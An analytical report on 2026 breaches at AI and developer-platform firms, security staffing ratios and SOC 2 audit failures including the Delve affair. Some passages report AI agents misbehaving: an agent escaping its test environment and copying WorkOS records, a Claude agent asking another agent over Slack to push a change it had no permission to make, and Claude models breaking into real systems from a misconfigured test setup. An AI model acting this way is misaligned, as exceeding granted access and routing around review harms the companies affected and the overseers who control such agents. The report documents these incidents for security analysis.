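In a breach at Cursor, one stolen key gave an attacker access to other credentials. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the attacker took a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from a storage area the two companies shared. The data was "agent traces", step-by-step records of what Cursor's coding assistant did for users, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models. Cursor had tried to remove secrets from the traces but had missed a few, and the attacker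 used those to get into some of the online tools used by Cursor's staff. The attacker found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials in those tools.

On October 29, the attacker used one of those credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor's users download add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. A theft from a supplier had led to a supply-chain attack on Cursor's own customers. The harm was much smaller than it might have been because Cursor kept its production systems and official updates separate, and the attacker never reached them.

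Notion had the least at stake but waited the longest for accurate information. Fireworks first contacted it on November 2, nine days after the second intrusion, about what turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks a day later. Fireworks did not say that customer data might be involved until November 6. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. The attackers obtained transcripts of chats with Notion's AI, most of which had no label showing who wrote them.

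David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. The customers also share some responsibility. Uber could have blocked the use of its supplier's credentials from unfamiliar networks, and Cursor has since extended such restrictions across its suppliers where possible.

Fireworks' service for running models does not keep customers' prompts or the answers by default, which seems to have helped, as the company reported no evidence that attackers had obtained any. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the company's bulletin, Fireworks withdrew unnecessary high-level privileges after the breaches. If some accounts had more access than they needed, that would help explain why the first intruder got so far.

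### The October 2026 attacks on developer platforms

Fireworks was one of many targets that month. Wiz counted at least nine developer platforms that attackers hit in October, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) lists six suppliers that told customers about leaked secrets in a single week, including LiteLLM again. Many of the targets run other companies' applications, so they store the keys of thousands of customers in one place.

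Zeabur, a small hosting platform, had the most obvious failure of routine security work. The attacker got in with the company's leaked credentials and read about 3.2 million environment variables. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date, and the company had not changed them since January 2024. It replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August 2026 but missed these tokens. Heaton reports that Zeabur will shut down by the end of the year.

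Railway, a larger hosting platform, published a much fuller account in *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The attacker combined several software flaws, moved between systems and decrypted customers' variables. Railway's engineers noticed about six and a half hours after the first exploit, which is sooner than most breaches are detected but too late to prevent the theft.

Northflank, another hosting platform, responded even faster. On October 30 its engineers reviewed an alert from Wiz within a minute and made their first change to the network 18 minutes later. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) shows that the company told customers to replace their keys about two hours after the alert, and soon advised them to assume that the attacker had decrypted every variable. Several customers confirmed that somebody had used their AI keys. A fast response helps less when thieves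 can copy thousands of secrets in minutes and start spending with them immediately.

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, grouped Northflank with two other suppliers of developer tools. Little is public about the attack on Trigger.dev. Two days after Arghire's article, WorkOS, which provides login systems for software companies, announced that its intruder was an AI agent that a security researcher had been testing. The agent had escaped from its test environment and copied sales and support records from an internal WorkOS tool. The researcher came forward and told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared.

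An agent got through WorkOS's defences even though nobody meant to attack the company. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists four faults. An internal tool was open to the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant only for development, it set no limit on how fast anyone could request records, and monitoring missed the agent for five days. An employee eventually noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a safer platform, but not this one.

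By October 7, an intruder had been copying data from TiDB Cloud, a database service, for about four weeks. OpenCode, a coding tool, disclosed a possible theft of API keys for AI providers (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026).

| Firm | How the intruder got in | What the intruder reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeabur | Leaked internal credentials | About 3.2 million variables from 321,810 accounts | Heaton |
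| TiDB Cloud | Stolen credentials of a service account | Internal data, including encrypted customer keys | Heaton |
| Railway | Several software flaws in combination | Decrypted variables from at most about 100,000 workspaces | Cooper and colleagues |
| OpenCode | Not stated | Possibly the AI keys of 1.4% of users | The Hacker News |
| Northflank | Undisclosed as of October 31 | Possibly all customers' variables | Northflank; KIberblick |
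| WorkOS | A predictable credential on a public tool | Sales and customer support records | WorkOS |

### Why stolen model access is worth money

LLMjacking is profitable because whoever steals a key to a language model can sell access to the model while the key's owner is billed for it. In a hypothetical case where a provider charges $10 for a certain amount of use and a thief sells the same amount for $3, the buyer saves $7 and the thief keeps all $3, because the victim pays the provider.

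Stolen model access is easier to turn into money than stolen personal data. It has ready buyers, including people who want to avoid the providers' prices and people the providers have banned, whereas a data thief must find somebody who can commit fraud with the data or persuade the victim to pay a ransom. Google and Mandiant researchers quoted by Greig say some gangs now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who sell it.

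In cryptojacking, an older version of this crime, thieves use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Google's researchers point out that cryptojacking uses up resources gradually, whereas stolen model access can run up a large bill within hours. Newer models and longer automated tasks cost more to run, so a thief with a single key can now run up a much larger bill than when most people used models for short chats.

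Thieves used Railway customers' stolen keys to run up $740,000 in charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026). That averages only about $7 for each of 100,000 workspaces, though many workspaces probably held no AI keys and customers may have cancelled some keys in time. An attacker would earn little from robbing a typical small developer, but a platform that stores many developers' keys is worth considerable effort to attack.

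### Old causes and new ones

Very little about the technical causes is new, and an experienced security engineer in 2015 would have recognised all four of WorkOS's faults. Long before ChatGPT, developers were leaving passwords in public code, databases open and old accounts active, and attackers were tampering with popular software.

AI has given thieves model keys to steal, which they can sell within hours, so companies that hold many keys are targets even if their other data has little value. AI products also create new places where secrets are stored. People paste passwords into chats, and coding assistants record them in traces that firms keep for training. Cursor's few missed credentials came from traces kept this way. The escaped agent at WorkOS is also new, because an accidental break-in used to require a person who at least knew which company's system they were trying to enter.

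The most common explanation for these problems is how fast AI companies grow and release products. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) quotes Wiz's researchers as writing that "rapid AI development and open collaboration can easily outpace security controls". The hypothesis is sensible, but their data does not test it, because almost every company on the Forbes list was growing fast and the study had no slow-growing group for comparison. The firm with 60 public projects and no leaks was presumably under the same pressure as the others.

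A shortage of time fits some cases well. WorkOS, for example, had not yet moved one tool to its safer platform, and unfinished work of this sort builds up at busy firms. But a temporary shortage of time is a weak explanation for Zeabur, which left the same tokens in place for 33 months and missed them even after a breach. Many of the firms that Wiz tried to warn had not set up an address for security reports, which doesn't take long. In these cases it seems more likely that nobody was responsible for these tasks.

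Because companies depend on shared tools, one intrusion at Fireworks could harm Uber, Cursor and Notion, and a few hours of bad LiteLLM releases affected thousands of firms. This dependence does not explain why Fireworks lost its credentials or why LiteLLM kept a permanent token in its build system. Sharing tools spreads the damage from a failure and gives attackers a better reason to look for one.

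AI-written code is a plausible cause of open databases. Someone who has never programmed can now publish an app without knowing that access rules exist, and will judge the app by whether it works. Escape's findings are consistent with this, but only a comparison with hand-written apps of similar size and age could show that AI made things worse. This cause also overlaps with speed, because people use AI-written code to release software sooner. There is little evidence so far that AI-written code explains the October attacks. WorkOS described an old tool with weak settings, and Zeabur's problem was a credential that predated most of today's coding agents.

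More capable attackers explain the timing better than the other theories do. Zeabur's tokens had the same weakness from at least January 2024, but the known breaches came in August and October 2026, after attackers had become more capable. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) describes how criminals adopted a tool made for authorised security tests, which the researcher was also using when an agent broke into WorkOS. Such tools can search many companies at once for ordinary mistakes, so a firm that was safe because nobody was looking may no longer be safe. The rising price of model access gives attackers another reason to look, and its effect is hard to separate from that of better tools.

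Better attackers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because many of the weaknesses existed before anyone exploited them. Wiz found AI companies' leaked keys without breaking into anything, and even a curious student could open a database with no access rules. The most defensible explanation is that AI companies had ordinary weaknesses, and attackers gained better tools and a stronger motive at about the same time. Rapid growth probably made some of those weaknesses more common. Researchers could measure this effect by repeating Wiz's search on firms of the same size and age that have grown at very different rates, then comparing how often they leak secrets and how long they take to cancel them.

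## Security staff compared with headcount, output and valuation

Some failures in the breach record look like work that nobody had time to finish, such as WorkOS's move of its internal tools to a safer platform. If a shortage of people contributes to breaches, outsiders might be able to spot trouble from a company's security ratio, the share of its employees who work in security. Companies have no general duty to publish this ratio. US rules require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk and who is responsible, but not how many people do the work. Most private companies don't file such reports.

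### Anthropic's figures

In May 2024, around 8% of Anthropic's employees worked on "security-adjacent areas", and the company expected that share to grow, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). In October it revised the policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new version included a security standard called ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to take roughly 5 to 10% of employees, counting both security and security-adjacent work.

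Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 standard into effect in May 2025. Under the heading "Resourcing", *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts security staff at 5.2% of headcount and describes the commitment as fulfilled. The share is just above the 5% at the bottom of the range. In a company of 1,000 people, the difference would be two employees. The share was also lower than a year earlier, although Anthropic had expected it to rise.

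The share of Anthropic's employees working on security fell from 8% in May 2024 to 5.2% in May 2025, but the security team may have either grown more slowly than the company or shrunk. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so if it had at least that many the following May, 5.2% was at least 49 people. Its headcount in May 2024 was probably between the 300 to 500 reported for late 2023 and the 940 at the end of 2024, so 8% would have been anywhere from 24 to 75 people.

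The two percentages may also cover different groups of people. The 2024 figure included everyone working on these areas during what Anthropic called "a surge of effort", while the 2025 figure included people in security and security-adjacent roles. An engineer lent to the security team for three months might be counted under the 2024 definition but not the 2025 one.

"Security-adjacent" can be read broadly or narrowly. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated web page apparently written for job candidates and hosted outside the company's site, lists compliance and corporate IT next to teams that investigate intrusions and manage secrets. Anthropic's 5.2% may or may not include compliance and corporate IT. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people has 30 security engineers, 10 compliance staff and 12 office IT staff. Its security ratio is 5.2% if all of them count and 3% if only the engineers do.

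Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July no longer sets a share of staff for security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, and it makes one official responsible for ensuring that the work has enough resources. The company says it found specific lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". This has some merit, because a firm can reach 5% by reclassifying IT staff as security staff, but outsiders no longer have a number they can check. Five percent of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September 2026 would be about 265.

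There is some evidence that Anthropic's permanent security team was too small in 2026. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had concluded by early April that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left their usual work to help. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

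Those 150 engineers equal about 3% of the September workforce. If regular security staff still made up near 5% of the workforce, the transfer could have increased security staffing by more than half. Anthropic had let its defences fall behind, but its own security staff noticed and had enough authority to halt product work. Many startups would struggle to do the same.

One company's figures cannot show whether 5% is high or low for an AI firm. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and xAI, or with startups such as Mercor, Lovable, Cursor and Fireworks, would require a count of security staff at each firm, taken on the same date and using the same definition of security work.

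The ratio also means little at very small firms. One firm that leaked secrets in the Wiz study had 14 members on GitHub, and five percent of 14 is less than one person. For a startup, it is more useful to know how many people it employed when it hired its first full-time security employee, and who was responsible for security before that.

### What established companies employ

The most widely quoted benchmarks come from IANS Research, which advises corporate security chiefs, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. IANS's *The Evolution of Security Organization Design* (2025) reports that companies with annual revenue of $50 million to $1 billion typically have 3 to 15 full-time security staff. Those with $1 billion to $10 billion have 15 to 49, and companies the size of the Fortune 500 have 50 or more.

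By this measure Anthropic looks well staffed. Its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion puts it in the middle band, and it probably had about 49 or more security staff by May of that year, which is at or above the top of that band. But the bands are based on revenue, and AI companies can earn far more per employee than most firms, so how well staffed a security team looks can depend on whether it is compared with revenue or headcount. If an ordinary company earns $300,000 per employee, it has about 3,300 employees at $1 billion in revenue, and 15 security staff are less than 0.5% of them. At Anthropic's recent rate of $6.6 million per employee, a company with the same revenue would have about 150 employees, and 15 security staff would be 10% of them.

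Headcount also excludes contractors. More than half of the Fortune 500-size companies in the IANS data pay outside providers for work such as detecting threats and responding to incidents. A startup with three security employees and a contractor monitoring its systems overnight may be better protected than one with six employees and no overnight monitoring.

The benchmarks are self-reported, and they describe what companies do rather than what is enough. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) draws on answers from 587 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security. Only 11% considered their organisations adequately staffed, falling to 6% among those with teams of fewer than 10 people. These executives are well placed to judge their own gaps, but they also have a reason to report a shortage, and IANS encourages them to use its data when they ask for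 more money. The survey also excludes firms with no security chief, which probably include many young startups.

The average security team in the survey grew by 7% in 2025 and by 31% in 2022, the fastest of the five years on record. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026. Its security team would have had to grow at the same rate, far faster than the survey average, to keep its share of the workforce steady.

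### A firm that grows tenfold

A firm can keep hiring security staff while their share of its headcount falls. In an example with invented numbers, a startup has 100 employees, of whom five, or 5%, work on security. It grows to 1,000 employees and triples its security team to 15, which is 1.5% of staff. Returning to 5% would take a team of 50, or 35 more hires. At the 7% annual growth that IANS found, the team would take almost 18 years to grow from 15 to 50.

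The firm's managers could truthfully announce that they had tripled the security team. They might not notice that security work is still going undone, because they see the cost of each new hire but may not see the missing work until something goes wrong. At least 10 of the 15 people on the team are also fairly new.

The ratio of security staff to employees can fall as a company grows without weakening its security, because some security work hardly increases with headcount. One person can write a rule requiring a second login step for every account, whether the company has 100 employees or 10,000. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, at a company of any size. A small company therefore needs a higher ratio than a large one for the same protection.

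Other work, such as checking suppliers and closing old accounts, grows at least as fast as the firm. If the startup's 15 people can automate most of this work, 1.5% may be enough, but they will probably be months behind if they do it by hand.

### Eight times as much code

Headcount is only a rough measure of what a security team has to protect, particularly where AI writes most of the software. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company adopts.

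If engineers and security staff both keep the same share of the workforce, each security employee then has eight times as much code to cover. If the security ratio also falls, the two effects multiply. The table continues the invented example, with output per employee rising eightfold as the firm grows and the startup's original output set at 100 units.

| | At 100 employees | At 1,000 employees | At 1,000, with the ratio restored |
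|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Security ratio | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Code shipped per quarter | 100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Code per security employee | 20 | 533 | 160 |

With 15 security staff, the load per person is about 27 times what it was. The 35 extra hires reduce that to eight times. The load per person would then match its earlier level only if the share of code that needs a security employee's attention fell to an eighth of what it was.

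Anthropic says that automated review absorbs much of the extra work. Several AI agents examine each proposed change, each looking for a narrow class of problem so that a mistake by one does not mislead the others. Clinton reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Another tool assesses the design of new projects, which saved the team that used to do this most of its time. Project teams can approve their own launches if Claude rates the risk as low enough. People still approve every change to some critical code. Elsewhere, they check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes.

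This answer has merit because human reviewers miss bugs too, especially when they are tired or hurried. Software can check the thousandth change of the day as thoroughly as the first. The work is also smaller than the volume of code suggests, since a long routine change may carry less risk than a single altered line in a login system.

However, the published results are more modest than the claim. A comment on a change does not necessarily mean that a vulnerability was found. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai site. The figures also come from Anthropic itself, and the process they describe is built on its own product.

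Automation also creates new work. After a model upgrade, a Claude agent that investigated faults but had no permission to change the live software asked another Claude agent over Slack to push its fix. A human reviewer caught the attempt. Anthropic now treats such agents as a possible insider threat and logs every action they take, so its security team has another large group of identities to manage.

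Automated checks can also create a backlog when a person has to review each warning. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for training its models faster than it could vet them. Software flagged faulty tasks, and a person judged each flag. Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the process. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These checks concerned training quality rather than break-ins, but a security team that depends on automated warnings could have the same problems.

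Reviewing code is also only part of a security team's job. Faster review of new code would probably have done little to stop the intruders who used leaked or stolen credentials at Zeabur and TiDB Cloud.

### Valuation as a yardstick

Commentators often compare a startup's security failures with its valuation, as though a company worth $10 billion should have defences to match. Valuation is relevant to security because it roughly indicates how much the owners could lose, how attractive the firm is to attackers and how much it can afford to spend.

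Valuation is most useful as evidence of ability to pay. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and spent very little of it. Suppose each security employee costs $1 million a year, a deliberately high guess. A team of 265 would then cost $265 million a year, or about 0.2% of the money raised. A company in this position cannot blame a small security team on lack of funds.

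Valuation measures only what a company's owners have at stake. The people whose data an intruder read in Uber's storage had no shares in Fireworks, and their losses would affect its valuation only if customers left or sued. Attackers care about what they can sell, so even a small platform such as Zeabur can be worth attacking.

Valuation is a poor guide to how many people a security team needs, mainly because it changes for reasons unrelated to the team's work. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between February and November 2026. A security team that kept pace would have had to grow as much, then shrink whenever the share price fell. Much better guides are the number of laptops, suppliers and customer keys a firm has, and the number of changes it makes to its live systems each week.

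### Whether more staff means fewer breaches

The IANS surveys cannot show whether larger security teams prevent breaches, because they cover budgets and teams but do not match the answers with later breaches. A study that did match them could still easily mislead, because large companies attract more attacks and also employ more security staff. Breaches and big teams will therefore tend to occur together even if the teams are doing a good job.

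An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a dedicated security team halves a firm's yearly chance of a breach, from 10% to 5% at a small firm and from 40% to 20% at a large one. Of 200 small firms, 20 have a team, and of 200 large firms, 180 do. Among the 200 firms without a team, 26 have a breach (18 small and 8 large), or 13%. Among the 200 with a team, 37 do (1 small and 36 large), or 18.5%. Someone who compared only these totals would conclude that security teams make breaches more likely, even though they halve the risk at firms of either size.

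Comparing firms of similar size removes the effect of size, but other errors remain. Companies often hire security staff because they have just had a breach, and a bigger team finds intrusions that a smaller one would have missed. Both can make security staff look ineffective. But firms that hire security staff early may also have careful managers who would have avoided trouble anyway, and the staff would then get credit for the managers' habits.

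Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers is also a weak before-and-after test, because the company moved them in response to rising exposure, and models and attackers kept changing while they worked. Anthropic lists new protections as the results, such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights. These are good signs, since each closes a known route for an attacker, but they do not show that breaches fell. The effort also did not cover the outside organisations that tested Anthropic's models. A misconfigured test environment at one of them let Claude models reach the internet and break into real computer systems.

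What the extra people work on probably matters as much as how many there are. At Zeabur, one person keeping a list of every administrator token, with a date for replacing each, would have been enough to catch the old ones. Without that list, a team of 20 might also have missed them.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by following AI firms of similar size and age over several years and recording when each hired security staff. The most informative hires would be those not prompted by a recent scare, such as hires that a new investor insisted on. Researchers should measure an outcome that doesn't rise just because a larger team finds more problems, such as the number of days a firm takes to cancel a leaked key after an outsider reports it.

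## Security certificates compared with actual practice

Customers can rarely find out how many security staff a supplier employs or how quickly it cancels a leaked key, so many ask for a security certificate instead. AI startups usually offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. LiteLLM held both in March 2026, when attackers published malicious software under its name.

### How a firm gets certified

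A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the safeguards, called controls, that a service company says protect its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues the standards for these examinations, and US state law allows only licensed accountants to perform them.

The company first decides which of its systems the SOC 2 report will cover, and which of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, according to Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*. Managers then describe the system, list its controls and sign a statement that the description is accurate. They may leave out controls that the company's suppliers run, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*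 (2022). For a startup that rents its servers and runs its models on another firm's platform, this can exclude much of what an attacker would target.

The accountant then tests the controls. A Type 1 report covers only their design on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months, and lists each test with its result. Both are meant to provide "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki, interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), compares this level of assurance to that of a financial audit. She objects to calling SOC 2 a certification, because two companies may both have reports even though their accountants examined very different things.

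A company that writes its own controls can word them so broadly that they are easy to meet. Hardly any company would fail a test of whether it "restricts access appropriately", but an accountant can check whether managers follow a rule to close a departing employee's accounts within 24 hours. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026), an accounting firm's guide, warns that broadly written controls provide little assurance.

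ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the processes organisations use to identify their security risks, decide what to do about them and check the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls. A company adopts those that its risk assessment calls for and has to justify leaving out the rest.

| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
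| What the examiner judges | Design of the controls on one date | Design and working of the controls over a period | The process for managing security risks |
| Who examines it | Licensed accountant | Licensed accountant | Certification body |
| What customers usually see | Description and opinion | Description, opinion, tests and results | A certificate stating its scope |
| Renewal | Firms usually move on to Type 2 | Yearly | Every three years, with yearly audits |

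### What a clean audit can miss

Neither certificate guarantees that a company can keep intruders out. Under one common control, each team's manager checks every three months who has access to the team's systems and removes access for anyone who no longer needs it. A company with 100 teams should produce 400 of these reviews a year, and an accountant might check 25 of them. If eight of the 400 never took place, there is about a 59% chance that the sample would include none of the eight, in which case the accountant would report no problem.

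A larger sample would catch more missed reviews, but not access that is missing from the managers' lists. If managers review only people's accounts, nobody checks the token that a build system uses to publish software. Managers could finish every review on time while a permanent token, like those Zeabur left unchanged for 33 months, kept working. An ISO 27001 auditor might ask how the firm finds such tokens, but a firm with a reasonable process can still overlook one.

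### Why startups buy certificates early

Large customers often want a security certificate before they sign a contract, because they can't inspect every supplier. A startup may therefore need one to win its first big customer, when it has few employees and perhaps no full-time security staff. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that many companies seek SOC 2 reports to meet contractual requirements, and that dozens of software vendors now sell help getting them, some promising results within weeks or even hours.

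Compliance vendors' advertising appeals to startups' fear of losing sales. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an LED truck that the vendor Scytale sent around New York's Tech Week to warn founders that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have. Scytale benefits if founders believe this, but customers do ask for these reports.

A startup under this pressure needs the report by a particular date, whether or not its security has improved. The vendor wants to keep the startup as a customer, and the accountant may depend on the vendor for referrals. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that an accountant's independence is at risk when a software vendor sets the fee or the deadline, or supplies a large share of the accountant's clients.

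### The Delve affair

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023 to sell software that prepares companies for these audits. The startup accelerator Y Combinator backed it, and in 2025 Delve raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor. Delve promised to get customers through the audits in days instead of months.

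In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email claiming that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft audit reports was open to anyone, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers a few days later. He acknowledged that human error had made a document public, but he called the email's claims false and said the audit reports were still valid.

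The allegations became public in March 2026, when an anonymous writer published an analysis of the leaked reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, says that the writer's employer was a Delve customer and that people at other customers helped. Of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 included the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* restates this as 493 nearly identical reports, which a shared sentence does not establish. DeepDelver separately makes the broader allegation that only the signature, a short company description and two diagrams really differed between reports.

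The test results are stronger evidence than the shared sentence. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports contained the same tests and conclusions. For example, each stated that no significant change in people or roles had occurred during the review period. Even if 95% of firms had no such change in a typical three months, the chance that 259 independent firms all had none would be about one in 600,000. Fast-growing startups would be especially unlikely to go three months without one.

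DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, although the customer had not yet described its company or signed anything. The writer alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked security training as complete for employees who had done none. The writer also claims that almost all customers went through two audit firms that approved whatever Delve gave them.

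The price also seems too low for thorough work. DeepDelver describes Delve cutting its offer from $15,000 to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* assumes an accountant's rate of about $300 an hour. At that rate, $6,000 pays for 20 hours. With cheaper staff and good software, the money could cover more work, but probably not 200 hours of testing and two audits. DeepDelver says Delve ran only an automated vulnerability scan.

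Delve denied the allegations in a March 20 response, summarised by Captain Compliance. It said that it provides a platform and does not conduct audits or issue reports. It said that independent, accredited auditors did that work and that customers could choose their own. It described templates as standard industry practice and the ready-made evidence as a starting point for customers to adapt.

Templates could reasonably explain much of the shared wording, since many startups run similar systems on the same few cloud services, but they don't easily explain identical test results, which should depend on what the auditor found at each company. Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts, so the auditors could have replaced the default results after doing their tests. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would show whether they did. DeepDelver's anonymous writer also says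 their own employer passed its audit with fabricated evidence, but that claim is harder for readers to check than the leaked files.

At the end of March, DeepDelver also accused Delve of selling another startup's open-source software as its own. Within days, Y Combinator asked Delve to leave and removed it from its directory. Captain Compliance quotes a message attributed to Y Combinator's chief executive that gave a breakdown of trust among founders as the reason. Y Combinator's decision is therefore not a finding that the audits were fake. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the investment firm Insight Partners, which led Delve's 2025 funding round, also distanced itself from the company.

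According to Infinity Compliance's timeline, Delve said on April 3 that a malicious actor posing as a customer had breached it. The next day Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during a period of rapid growth. He offered customers free new audits and penetration tests and announced a new network of auditors. He did not admit fraud, but the offer of new audits suggests that Delve may not have been fully satisfied with the old ones.

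### What regulators and accountants did

By early December 2026, no court or regulator was publicly known to have ruled on the allegations against Delve. WeMoral reports that "a class action followed" but names neither the court nor the parties, so its report is not enough to establish that the case exists.

The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, though its notice does not name Delve. It has not announced a result. The AICPA can discipline its members and refer unlicensed accountants to state boards, but it has no authority over a software company.

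The AICPA has also changed its guidance on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's audits. US firms that perform SOC 2 audits must undergo this review. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a May 2026 alert warning reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers may now compare about five files if they see signs of trouble. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits broke professional standards.

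Peer review is well suited to catching copied reports, because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another. However, peer reviewers can examine only enrolled firms. Someone who signs reports without a licence or avoids peer review would have to be caught another way, such as through a complaint to a state board.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable for them. Some of Delve's customers handle health records, which US law protects whether or not a firm has a certificate. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), points out that false reports could have misled these customers into thinking they were following that law.

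### Whether a sound audit would have saved LiteLLM

LiteLLM reportedly obtained both of its certificates through Delve. If DeepDelver is right about how Delve produced its reports, the certificates were almost worthless as evidence of LiteLLM's security. Even so, a genuine audit might not have prevented the compromise.

The attackers got in because LiteLLM's build system ran a tampered version of Trivy and held a permanent token for publishing software. Auditors like to see companies run security scanners such as Trivy, but the SOC 2 criteria cover access and software changes in general terms and do not specifically require a company to use a fixed version of each tool or to replace permanent tokens with short-lived ones. An accountant tests the controls the company has listed, so these two precautions would have come up only if LiteLLM had already thought of them or a careful examiner had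 raised them.

An audit might still have helped if the accountant had asked for a list of every credential that could publish LiteLLM's software, because someone compiling the list might have noticed the permanent token and replaced it. But a report on LiteLLM's paid service might not cover how the company publishes its free library. A sound audit would probably have reduced the risk slightly but is unlikely to have stopped this attack.

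After the compromise, LiteLLM hired Vanta, a competitor of Delve, to help it recertify for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. LiteLLM offers the new report to customers in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Switching vendors does not by itself make an audit more reliable, because Vanta, like Delve, sells software, and an accountant still has to do the testing. A customer should check who signed the report, which months it covers and whether it includes the systems that build and publish the library. The dates matter especially because LiteLLM told customers about leaked secrets again in October 2026.

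### Certificates at other breached firms

DeepDelver says that Lovable, the app-building tool, was a Delve customer and that Delve's salespeople repeatedly cited it as proof of quality. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Lovable later announced that it was moving to a rival platform, as did the voice-dictation company Wispr Flow and 11x, which makes AI sales software. Lovable exposed users' chats in 2026 when a software change accidentally reopened access to them. An accountant could have confirmed that a second employee had approved that change and still not have tested whether one user could read another's messages.

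The link between Mercor and Delve is less well supported. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) blames Mercor's breach on its trust in a "fraudulent compliance startup". One of the lawsuits it describes, filed on April 1, accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic protections. A worthless compliance report could have hidden such failings from Mercor's customers, and even from Mercor. But the intrusion Mercor confirmed came through malicious code in LiteLLM, which a better certificate would not have kept off Mercor's machines.

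Fireworks AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all advertised SOC 2 reports to business customers. The reports are restricted to readers who know the system, such as customers and business partners, so the public can't check whether they covered the systems involved in each company's incidents. Most firms that sell software to large companies need security certificates, so it is unsurprising that breached AI companies have them.

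### Whether certified firms have fewer breaches

Little research compares firms with and without certificates. Schoenfeld assembled one of the first large collections of SOC audits and found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies have them, at an added cost of roughly $900,000 a year. He did not study whether audited companies are breached less often. A simple comparison of breach rates would be misleading, as it is for security teams, because companies that manage other businesses' data buy more audits and attract more attackers.

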